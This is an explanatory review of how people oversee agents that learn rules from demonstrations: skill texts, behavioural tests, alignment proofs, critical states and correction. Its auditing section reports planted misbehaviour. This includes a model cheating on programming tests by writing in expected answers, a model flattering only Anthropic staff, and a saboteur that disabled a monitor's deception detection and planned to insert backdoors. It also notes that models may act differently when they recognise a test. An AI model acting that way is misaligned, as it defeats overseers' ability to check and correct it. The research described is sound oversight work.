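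GPT-5.5's average score on the office tasks rose from 74.73 to 85.27 out of 100 when it used its own skills, and the share of tasks it completed in full rose from 23% to 48%. On the broader test, skills raised the scores of four models by 3.11 to 7.50 points. The researchers also changed each office task while keeping the old skill. For example, they changed one task from picking the three largest holdings in an account to picking the two smallest. The old skills still raised scores by 3.93 to 8.64 points, so they were more than transcripts of the recordings.

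However, every task came with a written instruction, both when the agent drafted the skill and when a model used it. The instruction for the changed task explicitly asked for the two smallest holdings. The skills therefore helped models carry out goals that someone had already stated, whereas an agent learning from the clerk's recording would have to work out the goal itself.

The method used to turn a demonstration into text also affects what the overseer gets to read. *Work2Skill* compared the texts that three methods produced from the same recording of a restaurant booking, in which the user wanted several fallback restaurants inspected before the booking was final. With two of the texts, GPT-5.5 made the booking but didn't finish inspecting the fallbacks, and scored 55 out of 100. With the third, which stated the intermediate requirements explicitly, it scored 100.

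### What the clerk agrees to

Suppose the clerk's draft contains the line "Pay routine invoices that match a purchase order". She reads it, agrees and saves the skill. By "routine" she means small sums to suppliers on file, which is rule C. The model that runs the skill takes "routine" to mean an ordinary amount, under £1,000, which is rule A. Of every 100 invoices with a matching order, it pays the 25 small ones from suppliers on file, as she wants, but also the 25 small ones from suppliers not on file, which she believes she has ruled out.

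Her agreement with the rule doesn't show what she wants done about new suppliers. She read it carefully and nothing in it is false, but she would have agreed to the same words whichever meaning the model was using. She would have caught "pay every invoice that arrives" by reading it, because that rule is wrong on any interpretation.

Here the stated rule and the operative rule differ because two readers understood one word differently. They can also differ when the wording is clear, since agents sometimes break explicit rules. In both cases, the cause is that the model interprets a skill rather than running it as a program. The agent's software puts the skill's text into the model's context, the material that a model receives along with a request, and the model works out what to do. OpenAI describes a skill as "reusable context" for the task. In the tests in *Work2Skill*, the skills came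 with a note saying that they were advisory and that the model should adapt them to the current screen. The clerk has read only the skill, but the agent's policy also depends on the model, the request and everything else in the context.

In one *Work2Skill* experiment, two models used the skills that GPT-5.5 had written for the office tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 85.27 with them, and Qwen3.5-9B, a weaker model, scored 36.66. Most of that gap is a difference in ability, because the two models scored 74.73 and 24.27 without any skills, so the result is not evidence that they would interpret "routine" differently. But it does mean that approving a skill's text does not settle what an agent will do with it. If the supplier of the clerk's agent replaces the model in August, she will not have seen the new model use the skill she approved in June.

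Software engineers have been writing rules for agents by hand. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 files of rules that engineers at one technology company had written for a coding agent, which receives them before each prompt. Some of the rules only link to a style guide, while others spell out the key steps. An engineer who writes "follow local style" knows what she meant, but the clerk is reading sentences written by a model and may read her own meaning into them without noticing.

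Agents seem to follow written rules more closely when the wording is precise. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared the instructions of an agent that helps people reflect with the agent's behaviour in a randomised trial. Some rules set countable limits, such as two sentences per reply, while others described a manner, such as not being overly agreeable. When a second study gave the same model different instructions, its behaviour changed to match the countable rules. It did not comply with the rules about validating what people said or challenging them. Its habit of validating changed only partly, and its readiness to challenge did not change. The comparison is rough, because the two studies also had different participants and the human coders often disagreed about what counted as a challenge.

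"Routine" refers to nothing that anyone can count, even though it does not describe a manner. The clerk could replace it with "under £1,000, from a supplier we have paid at least three times" and then check the agent's payments against a bank statement, but only if she realises that the word needs replacing.

### Rules that run as written

A vague word does less harm if the computer executes the same text that the overseer reads. In programming by example, a person supplies a few inputs with the outputs she wants, and the system searches for a short program that produces them. For instance, a spreadsheet user types "Ortiz" beside "Maria Ortiz". She may want the last word of the name or everything after the first space. A program for either rule gives "Ortiz" here, but for "Ana de Souza" the first gives "Souza" and the second gives "de Souza". The system can show her both programs, and the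 computer will run exactly the code she picks. If she can't read code, the system has to paraphrase the program in English, which can make the rule vague again.

Mayer, Soares, Grechkin and colleagues (2015), in *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example*, tested two ways to help people choose the program they wanted. One let users browse the programs that fitted their examples, and the other asked them questions about particular pieces of their own data. Both reduced errors without lengthening the task, and users slightly favoured the questions for giving them confidence in the result. Lau (2009), in *Why Programming-by-Demonstration Systems Fail*, drew lessons from three systems that learned from demonstrations. No such technology was in wide use by then, and she regarded usability as a critical barrier. Her recommendations to developers included showing users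 a model of the task that they can understand.

Searching for a program works when a small programming language covers the whole task, as it does for splitting names. No such language covers reading a scanned invoice and judging what kind of work it is for. Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT GYM*, therefore use exact rules for only part of the job. Their system, which they built at Google Cloud and demonstrate on invoice processing, leaves the original agent alone and adds a layer of correction rules after it. When the agent gets a case wrong, an expert describes in ordinary words what should have happened. A language model turns her description into a rule with conditions, such as "the supplier is not on file", and an action, such as "hold the payment". Ordinary program code, which the model cannot bypass, then runs three tests:

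1. It checks that the rule has the required format.
2. It applies the conditions to the case the expert complained about. If they don't match that case, the model broadens them.
3. It applies the conditions to a sample of other cases. If they match any they shouldn't, the model adds conditions, such as a supplier's name or a range of amounts, to exclude them.

The cycle repeats up to three times. The expert then sees the rule, with a warning if unwanted matches remain, and can approve it or ask for changes. Any changes go through the same tests. No rule takes effect without her approval. Before storing an approved rule, the system checks for conflicts with existing rules, such as overlapping scope or the same priority. It also backs up the whole set so that someone can undo the change, and records who approved the rule, when and for which cases. An administrator can later switch a rule off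 without deleting it.

The clerk might propose to hold every invoice from a supplier not on file. That rule would hold 60 of every 100 invoices that have a matching order, including the £4,200 one. If she wants to hold all 60, the rule is right. But Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues count every case the rule matches besides the £4,200 invoice as collateral, so the model might narrow the rule to invoices of £1,000 or more, which leaves 35, or to the supplier of that invoice. She would then have to notice that the narrower rule no longer did what she asked. Knowing which past invoices it matched would help her more than rereading the rule.

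A rule's conditions use 21 fixed operations, such as testing whether two values are equal or whether a number exceeds a limit. Matching therefore doesn't depend on how a model interprets words, and the same invoice always gives the same answer. The action is less predictable. If the correct value is known in advance, the system writes it into the record, but for more complicated corrections it uses a language model to work out the new values or finish the processing.

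The original agent also remains as hard to inspect as before. A separate rules book describes how it is meant to process invoices, but people wrote that book by hand for the demonstration. Ghiasnezhad Omran and colleagues propose having a language model examine an agent's code, prompts and sample runs and write a note on what the system does. Experts could then compare the note with the original specification and look for missing or unintended behaviour. The researchers leave open how to measure whether the note describes the system accurately.

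Before the expert approves a rule, the tests establish that it has the right format, matches the case that prompted it and has been tried on a sample of other cases. The researchers also claim that the tests guarantee the rule is correct, which is more than the tests establish. They do not report how often approved rules turn out to be right.

### Preferences inferred from edits

Exact conditions are of little use for something like the tone of an email. The writing assistant built by Gao and colleagues infers descriptions of a user's preferences from her edits, and she can read and change those descriptions. But correcting one may make little difference if others contain the same mistake, because each draft can draw on the descriptions stored for several similar documents.

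To test the descriptions, the researchers compared them with the preferences they had given their simulated user, which differed by type of document. For encyclopedia pages, the user wanted brief bullet points. For news articles, it wanted playful storytelling in short sentences for young children. A description counted as right if a text-similarity score placed it closer to the true preference for that type of document than to the preference for any other type. "Short, playful sentences" could pass that test for news articles without mentioning children, and a person who read it in her settings might well approve it too.

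Gao and colleagues say the readable descriptions are an advantage because users can correct them. But their simulated user edited only drafts, so the experiments can't show whether people would read the stored descriptions or spot the faulty ones.

### Whether reading helps people find mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies at Microsoft Research that come closer to answering that. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology firm checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The participants judged finished tasks rather than learned rules, but they faced a similar difficulty because the agent had often settled an unclear point without asking.

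In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves and could read its full record of steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, ten gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price that it couldn't find. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed this.

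The second study compared three summaries of a finished task:

- a flowchart of the agent's steps;
- a paragraph with links to the evidence;
- a specification, which listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between summaries, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

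For the third study, the researchers added a specification to the ordinary record of steps and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record alone. Half of the answers were wrong. The effect sizes below are Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples.

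| Measure | Record of steps only | With requirements and assumptions | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct verdicts out of 48 instead of 35. The saving in time is larger, but only the interval for misplaced confidence excludes zero, and just barely. With 12 people, these results are uncertain, but the specification may have made people faster and more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

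Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the specifications by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, participants saw a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the extra confidence. The clerk runs the same risk with a neatly written skill, because both she and the agent may treat the text as proof that the rule is right. The participants could also search the web and often redid the task themselves, which may have evened out the results. Several said they wouldn't go to that trouble in everyday life.

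Many participants relied heavily on the requirements. They also used the list of assumptions, though half of them thought it would be more useful in everyday work than in the study. Three disagreed with some of the assumptions and would have changed them if the task had been their own. An entry such as "Assumed that 'routine' means under £1,000" might be the most useful line in the clerk's skill, since it gives her something to disagree with. But an agent can only list the assumptions it has identified, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was missing.

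Many published skills lack basic information that would help a reader understand them. In *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications*, Wen (2026) scanned 878 cybersecurity skills from public collections for headings and phrases that suggest four kinds of information. The scan found that 92% of the skills named the inputs, tools or evidence they rely on, 63% named the output to expect, 51% stated some limit on what they cover and 19% showed an example. Only 2.3% had all four. Wen did not check the results by hand or test any readers, so the percentages are approximate and do not measure how well people understand the skills.

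Wen then tried to set up a first trial of six skills that detect suspicious network traffic, using only what their files explained. One file included a sample of the expected output, and that was enough. The other five lacked details such as the exact command to run or the input format, so Wen had to look for them in the accompanying code.

An example could help the clerk in the same way. If her draft included "Invoice for £300, matching order, supplier never paid before: pay", she would see what the agent means by "routine" more quickly than from a definition. Wen cautions that an example is also a claim about what a skill does, and that the skill may not reliably produce the result shown. The clerk would have to give the agent a similar invoice to find out whether it pays.

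## Checking by testing behaviour when the rule cannot be inspected

If the agent hasn't written down a rule, or the clerk doesn't trust what it wrote, she can give it dummy invoices and see what it does. Two are enough to tell rules A, B and C apart. Both match a purchase order, but one is for £2,000 from a supplier on file and the other is for £100 from a supplier the firm has never paid.

| Rule the agent follows | £2,000, supplier on file | £100, new supplier |
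|---|---|---|
| A: under £1,000 | Hold | Pay |
| B: supplier on file | Pay | Hold |
| C: both | Hold | Hold |

Each invoice is a distinguishing case, because the agent would treat it differently under at least two of the rules. An invoice for £5,000 from a new supplier would not help her tell the rules apart, since the agent would hold it under all three. One invoice cannot separate all three rules, because the agent can only pay or hold it. In general, n pay-or-hold tests can separate at most 2ⁿ rules.

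The clerk can find these two invoices by thinking about it, but a spreadsheet system that learns from examples may have thousands of candidate programs. Such program synthesis systems can take two programs that fit everything the user has shown them and search for an input on which the outputs differ. They often use a constraint solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. For rules A and B, the condition is that one rule pays the invoice and the other holds it, and the solver might return "£2,000, on file". The user supplies the right output for that input, and the system discards every program that gets it wrong, then repeats the search with two of the remaining programs. The search ends when no input separates any two of the remaining programs, so they all do the same thing and the system can keep any of them.

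In that procedure, the system learns from the user's answers. The clerk is testing a finished agent, so she compares the agent's answers with her own.

The clerk's test can mislead her if the agent follows a rule she hasn't thought of. An agent that pays suppliers on file up to £3,000 would pay the first dummy invoice and hold the second, so she would conclude that it follows rule B. She would discover the mistake when it held an £8,000 invoice from a known supplier, which would do little harm. But an agent that pays small invoices from any supplier whose name resembles one on file would hold both dummies, as under rule C, and later pay a fraudster who bills as "Harris & Son" instead of "Harris & Sons". An agent that is stuck and never pays anything would also hold both dummies. Adding a £300 invoice from a known supplier would expose the stuck agent, but not the one that confuses similar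 names. The clerk learns from the test that her list of rules is incomplete only if the agent's answers match none of them, as they would if it paid both dummies.

### A driving test for goals

Brown and colleagues worked out how short such a test can be when an agent makes long series of decisions and its goal is a reward function. They compare it to a driving test, a short exam that the same examiner can give to any candidate. The agent passes if it is value aligned with the person, which they define with a tolerance ε. A policy π′ is ε-value aligned if, for every state s,

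V*(s) − V^π′(s) ≤ ε.

Here V*(s) is the highest reward that can be expected starting from s, and V^π′(s) is the reward expected from the agent's policy, both measured by the person's own reward function. If the clerk measured reward in pounds and set ε at 50, the agent would pass only if its decisions cost the firm at most £50 more than the best possible decisions, wherever it started. An agent that handled 999 situations perfectly and lost £4,200 in the thousandth would fail. Exact alignment means ε is 0.

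A tester who wants exact alignment needs to know which reward functions are safe for the agent to have. The consistent reward set is too generous, because it includes reward functions that merely permit the right behaviour. The aligned reward set is

ARS(R) = {R′ | OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)},

where R is the person's reward function, R′ is the agent's, and OPT gives the set of optimal policies. *Every* policy that is best under R′ must also be best under R.

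The two sets differ when the agent is indifferent between actions. Suppose the clerk follows rule C and the agent's weights are −1 for paying at all, 1 if the invoice is small and 0.5 if the supplier is known. Paying a small invoice from a known supplier earns 0.5, so the agent pays it. Paying a small invoice from a new supplier earns 0, the same as holding it. Following rule C is optimal under these weights, so the weights are in the consistent set. But paying every small invoice from a new supplier is also optimal, so the weights are not in the aligned set.

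Ruling out such ties turns the test into a list of strict inequalities. For rule C, with the weights written w₀, w₁ and w₂ in the same order, they are:

- w₀ + w₁ + w₂ > 0 (pay small invoices from known suppliers);
- w₀ + w₁ < 0 (hold small ones from new suppliers);
- w₀ + w₂ < 0 (hold large ones from known suppliers);
- w₀ < 0 (hold large ones from new suppliers).

The last inequality follows from the others. Adding the second and third gives 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂ < 0, and since w₀ + w₁ + w₂ is positive, w₀ must be negative. Brown and colleagues use linear programming to remove such redundant checks. This leaves the clerk with three checks, which correspond to her two dummy invoices and one more like those she recorded.

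How she carries out the checks depends on what she can ask the agent. Brown and colleagues prove that an efficient test for exact alignment exists for four types of question, provided that the agent is rational and its reward is a weighted sum of features that the tester also uses:

- **The weights themselves.** One question is enough, because the tester can put the answer straight into the inequalities.
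- **The reward in particular states.** With k weights she needs at most k answers, from which she can calculate the weights.
- **The agent's estimates of future reward.** Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next from the value of an action leaves the immediate reward. This takes at most k(d + 1) questions, where d is the largest number of states that one action can lead to.
- **Which of two runs the agent prefers.** Each answer gives one inequality. Random comparisons shrink the range of possible weights exponentially, so the tester needs relatively few.

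In one small simulated world, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without entering the water. Two comparisons were enough to verify any rational agent that used the same features. The first was whether it would rather reach the goal than wander on land, and the second was whether it would rather walk on land than in water.

The clerk can't see her agent's weights and can only watch what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can only sample an agent's actions, and assumes nothing about how it chooses them, cannot establish exact alignment with any finite number of samples. The agent might act partly at random. If it holds new suppliers' invoices 95% of the time and pays the rest, it has a 36% chance of holding twenty in a row. The clerk would need to test it on 59 invoices to bring the chance that it holds them all below 5%, and no number would bring it to zero. If she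 could read the agent's action probabilities directly, and there were only finitely many situations, she could check every situation.

The paper proves that a tester who can build her own test environments can establish ε-alignment with just two of them. The result covers every environment that has the same states and reward function, even if the available actions and their consequences differ. The proof rescales rewards so that the tester's best state is worth 1 and her worst is worth 0. Suppose she values some state at 0.6 and can accept an error of 0.05. In the first environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst, and it should stay. In the second, the chance of the best state is 65%, and it should gamble. An agent that does both must value the state at between 0.55 and 0.65. If the agent makes the right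 choice in every state, its whole reward function is close to hers.

Asking two questions takes more work than it sounds, because the answer to each is the agent's entire policy. With 1,000 states, the tester would have to look at 1,996 choices. She also has to build a world in which the agent can, from any state, take a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst, which is possible in a simulator but not in an accounts office. The rescaling divides by the gap between the agent's best and worst states, so the proof doesn't cover an agent that is indifferent to everything, and such an agent could pass by luck.

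### How far the proofs apply to real agents

To draw conclusions about cases she hasn't tried, the tester can assume that the agent is rational, meaning that it always picks an action that maximises some reward function. This assumption alone rules out no behaviour, because every action maximises a reward that is always zero. Combined with a fixed list of features that the reward can depend on, the assumption rules out a great deal, but the clerk's agent may not satisfy it. A language model working from a written procedure can pay an invoice on one run and hold the same invoice on the next. It can also respond to wording that nobody would include in a reward function.

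The fixed list of features matters just as much. The clerk could leave large invoices from new suppliers out of her test only because the rewards for size and supplier are added together. Suppose the agent has also learned a bonus for large invoices from new suppliers, perhaps because the examples it learned from included urgent deposits. It could pass all three checks and still pay the £4,200 invoice that caused the original trouble. Brown and colleagues call shared features their biggest assumption. They point out that a neural network can learn the features. Researchers have also built robots that detect when a person's input doesn't fit their existing features and ask about the missing one. Brown and colleagues also argue that a test based on approximately the right features is still useful. That seems fair for screening out bad agents, but an approximate test no longer proves that an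 agent is aligned.

The tester must also know her own reward function. The clerk did not fully know hers, because she had no view on new suppliers until one sent her an invoice. For such cases, Brown and colleagues propose asking the person to make a series of comparisons, inferring a reward function from the answers and generating the test from that. They tried this in a driving simulator with a simulated person whose reward function they knew. The best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of these had only six questions, chosen from 100 comparisons. In a small pilot with comparisons from real people, the resulting test was 72% accurate. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in finding out what the person wants before testing the agent.

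Finally, the agent must behave in the test as it does at work, and a model that can recognise a test might not.

### Showing the overseer where the choice matters most

An overseer who can't write an exam can still look at a few well-chosen situations. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, proposed choosing the ones in which the agent's action makes the most difference. On an empty motorway it hardly matters whether a car speeds up slightly, but when the car in front brakes hard, only one response will do. They define a state s as critical if

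max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where Q(s, a) is the future reward that the agent expects from action a, the maximum and average are over all its actions, and t is a threshold that someone has to choose. If paying an invoice is worth 10 and holding it 9.8, the difference is 0.1. If paying would lose £4,200 and holding would lose nothing, it is 2,100. (An alternative definition, for agents that act partly at random, counts a state as critical when the agent nearly always picks the same few actions there. It proved less reliable.)

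The researchers first tested how people react to mistakes in a set of critical states. They recruited 72 people online and showed most of them a few positions from Pong, with the action the agent would take in each. Some saw a correct set, while others saw a set with one fault, such as a wrong action, a missing critical position, or a position wrongly included as critical. A comparison group was told only that the agent won 95% of its games. People who saw a wrong action trusted the agent much less than those who saw the correct set, and the difference was statistically significant on all three questions about trust. A missing or wrongly included position made no significant difference to those ratings, though there was weak evidence that people who saw either fault would take over the controls more often. Almost half of those who saw a correct set still said they would take over in a position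 much like one the agent had handled properly.

In the second study, sixty people each judged two neural networks that had learned to steer a simulated car through traffic. The networks had similar crash rates, about once in 700 time steps for the better one and once in 640 for the worse one, but the worse one failed in some simple traffic situations that the other could handle. For each network, the researchers took the most critical 10% of the states it had encountered, grouped similar ones together and showed some participants one state from each of ten groups. Other participants watched a minute of driving or saw ten states picked at random.

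Only the group that had seen the critical states chose to take over significantly more often from the worse driver than from the better one. This group also tended to rate the better driver as more trustworthy, but most of the differences in ratings were not significant. They were more willing than the other groups to leave either driver in control, so seeing critical states may raise people's trust in a poor agent as well as help them tell it from a good one.

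Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is demanding for the overseer, who has to know the task and notice which critical situations are missing. The Pong results suggest that people don't react much to omissions. This is a problem for the clerk because the agent's own values determine which situations are on the list. If the agent has learned rule A, a new supplier doesn't make an invoice any more critical to it, so the ten examples might not include one.

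Brown and colleagues reversed the method. Their tester picks the states that are critical under her own reward function and asks the agent what it would do in each. If the clerk already knew that new suppliers mattered, she would be sure to include one. In simulated grid worlds, this method took many more questions than their other tests, because many critical states matter for the same reason.

### Asking the agent to predict the teacher

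The clerk could also keep paying invoices herself while the agent shows what it predicts she will do next. In *Eager*, Cypher (1991) called this "anticipation" and used it to show people how his system had generalised from their actions. Eager detected repetition in HyperCard, a program for building stacks of linked cards. For example, if a user was copying the subject line of each message in a stack into a numbered list, an icon appeared after two messages and Eager highlighted the third subject line in green. When the user went back to the list, Eager showed its prediction that she would type "3."

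According to chapter 9 of *Watch What I Do*, a collection on programming by demonstration, Eager highlighted in green what it predicted the user would choose next. If she chose something else, she could see at once that Eager had inferred the wrong pattern, and Eager used her actual choice to revise its program. Once she was confident in the predictions, she clicked the icon and Eager finished the task. Wrong predictions did no damage because she was still doing the work herself. She also didn't have to invent test cases.

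However, the cases that come up in ordinary work may not distinguish between the possible rules. Suppose the clerk follows rule C and the agent has learned rule A. The two rules give different results for small invoices from new suppliers, which make up 25 of every 100 invoices with a matching order. She has a 42% chance of seeing three correct predictions in a row and a 6% chance of seeing ten. If the agent has learned rule B, the results differ for only 15 in 100, and the chances are 61% and 20%. If they differ for one invoice in a thousand, she has about a 90% chance of seeing a hundred correct predictions in a row before she hands over. Her confidence is then justified for common invoices, but she has learned almost nothing about rare ones.

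Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, measured what predictions do for the teacher. They asked 87 people online to teach a simulated learner to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those in an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Each person taught the task twice. The second time, the learner moved towards the bin it expected before the teacher's choice appeared, and in most cases it moved faster when it was more confident. The learners came in three versions:

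| What the learner started with | Effect of showing predictions on what it learned | Effect on the teacher's estimate of the learner |
|---|---|---|
| No preference between sorting rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| A strong preference for the nearest bin | Learned more | No significant improvement |
| No information about shape | Learned less | More accurate for the shape rule |

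The third learner could not learn the shape rule. Teachers who saw its predictions gave it more examples, and kept trying until they realised this. The extra examples didn't help the learner, but the teachers found out what it couldn't learn, which an overseer needs to know. If the clerk's agent can't see the list of approved suppliers, it will keep making wrong predictions about the same kind of invoice, and she will learn that it needs access to the list or shouldn't handle those invoices.

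Every participant first taught without seeing the predictions, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The researchers chose this order because people who saw the predictions first would have found out how the learner worked. They gave everyone a practice task and a quiz beforehand to limit the effect of practice.

They then repeated the experiment with 17 students and a real robot, which turned its head towards the bin it expected. Nobody told the students what the movement meant. Nine worked out that it related to what the robot had learned, and they taught better and judged the robot's grasp of the nearest-bin rule more accurately. The rest thought the robot was watching the object or nodding, and they got no benefit, since an overseer can't use a prediction as a check without knowing that it is a prediction. Almost nobody noticed that the speed of the movement showed how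 confident the robot was. Because there were so few students, all from one university, the researchers describe these results only as trends.

### Looking for a hidden objective

These tests work only if someone produces a case in which the agent goes wrong. Researchers have therefore tried to find hidden rules by examining a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They usually fine-tune a model to have a particular behaviour, train it not to reveal that behaviour, and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often the auditors succeed.

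Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in 2025. They had trained a model to have a hidden aim of pleasing reward models and 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, for example that they favour recipes containing chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the aim. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break down a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes text) into features that people can often name.

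An auditor who also has a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning can compare the two. *Diff Mining* (2026) did this with the same hidden beliefs, looking for words that the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability than the original did. These included "chocolate", "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the 52 beliefs, and "AI", which points to the beliefs' common theme. The clerk's software supplier might be able to make this comparison, but she would need both versions to do it herself.

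Human audits are hard to repeat because people can't audit the same model again once they know the answer. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) notes that auditors also vary in skill. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced human auditors with an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated 56 models with a total of 14 different hidden behaviours, including flattering the user, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most experiments it had one additional tool. After a fixed amount of investigation it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. They repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

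| What the investigating agent could use besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of raw text, with a second model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| User messages written by the audited model, with a second model varying the context | 53.2% |
| Replies whose first words a second model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
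| Activations shifted towards "honesty" | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools didn't need access to the model's internals. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models but did less well overall. Shifting the activations towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on those. In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

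One planted behaviour resembles the clerk's problem quite closely, because it depended on a condition that an auditor might never think to test. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. The investigator rarely found this with chat alone, and no tool that used activations helped. Having the model write the *user's* messages worked far better. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how it treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behaviour with this tool in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on each of two versions of the model. An agent that has learned from examples may likewise reveal which cases it treats differently if someone asks it to write typical examples of the work instead of doing it.

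Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Agents that learn from demonstrations are more like the hardest group, although people do not normally train them to hide what they have learned.

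*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise found that the training method strongly affects how easily a planted behaviour can be detected from a model's internals using tools. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied this effect in models similar to the clerk's agent. Each model followed a hidden rule to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone should buy a car with certain attributes. The original training had damaged the models' other abilities, and one model could not give any reason when asked to explain a decision. The researchers retrained 80 models on the same rules with a gentler method, gave an AI investigator nine tools in turn, and scored the rule it inferred by how well it predicted new decisions.

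One tool, the logit lens, shows which words are already likely outputs partway through a model's computation. It improved most on the models whose general knowledge and conversation had recovered most. This is a correlation, but it means a tool's poor result may be partly due to damage in the test model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also judges tools by whether they help to predict behaviour. It describes as unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally. The clerk's agent would have picked up rule A naturally, without anyone intending it.

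Companies also use audits to decide whether to release a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's procedure on five models. They had trained three of these to sabotage the company's work, but had not trained them to hide it. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations and wrote reports. One of the researchers, who didn't know which models were which, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs using those reports and conversations. He classified all five models correctly.

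The automated agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage in the other two, but that evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of conversations, many of which showed lesser faults. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. In one, a model that had to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the parts that detected deception. Similarly, the clerk could sort a month of payments by how unusual they are and read the top twenty, instead of relying on the agent's error rate.

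Even this successful audit missed some evidence. When someone gave one of the saboteurs the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", it continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors into Anthropic's systems. The auditor hadn't found that response in his two hours.

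## Correcting the agent, and what it learns from a correction

Suppose the clerk's agent has learned to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, and she catches it about to pay the £4,200 invoice. She stops the payment and types "don't pay this one". This corrects at least one output. She may also want to change the rule, for example so that the agent checks a supplier's bank details before every payment. Or she may want to keep the rule but change when it applies, so that the agent pays matching invoices only from suppliers on file.

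Her message fits all of these. Even if the agent assumes that she wants it to hold some future invoices, it has to guess which ones:

| What the agent could take her to mean | Future invoices it would hold, out of 100 with a matching order |
|---|---|
| Hold this invoice only | 0 |
| Hold anything from this supplier | Depends on how often the supplier bills |
| Hold large invoices from new suppliers | 35 |
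| Hold every invoice of £1,000 or more | 50 |
| Hold every invoice from a supplier not on file | 60 |
| Hold everything except small invoices from suppliers on file | 75 |

Rules A, B and C, in the last three rows, would each have held this invoice, so the correction gives the agent no reason to prefer one to another. It eliminates only "pay whatever matches an order". If she adds "we've never used this supplier", the invoice's size alone is unlikely to be her reason, but the agent still can't tell whether she would hold a £100 invoice from another new supplier. If it guesses too narrowly, she has to repeat the correction, and if it guesses too broadly, it stops paying invoices she wanted paid.

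### Correcting an agent while it acts

Many agents take long series of actions, in which a small mistake can lead to a situation the overseer never demonstrated. Suppose paying an invoice takes 20 actions, and the clerk's agent, trained by behaviour cloning, chooses the wrong action on 1% of the screens in her recordings. If mistakes never affected what came next, the agent would average 0.2 mistakes per invoice. But if it mistypes an account number, the bank shows an error message that no recording contains, and the agent may get every remaining action wrong.

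In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show that an agent with an error rate of ε in the states the expert visits can, in the worst case, make up to T²ε mistakes in a run of T actions. Roughly, the agent has a chance of ε of going wrong at each of T steps, and may then keep making mistakes for up to T more. At an error rate of 1%, that comes to 4 mistakes on an invoice that takes 20 actions and 16 on one that takes 40. Most tasks probably lead to fewer mistakes than this, but in some the number does grow with the square of the length.

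Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects corrections in the situations the agent itself gets into:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a policy to copy her.
2. The policy runs, and the system records the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action she would have taken.
4. The developer adds the new labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection and goes back to step 2.

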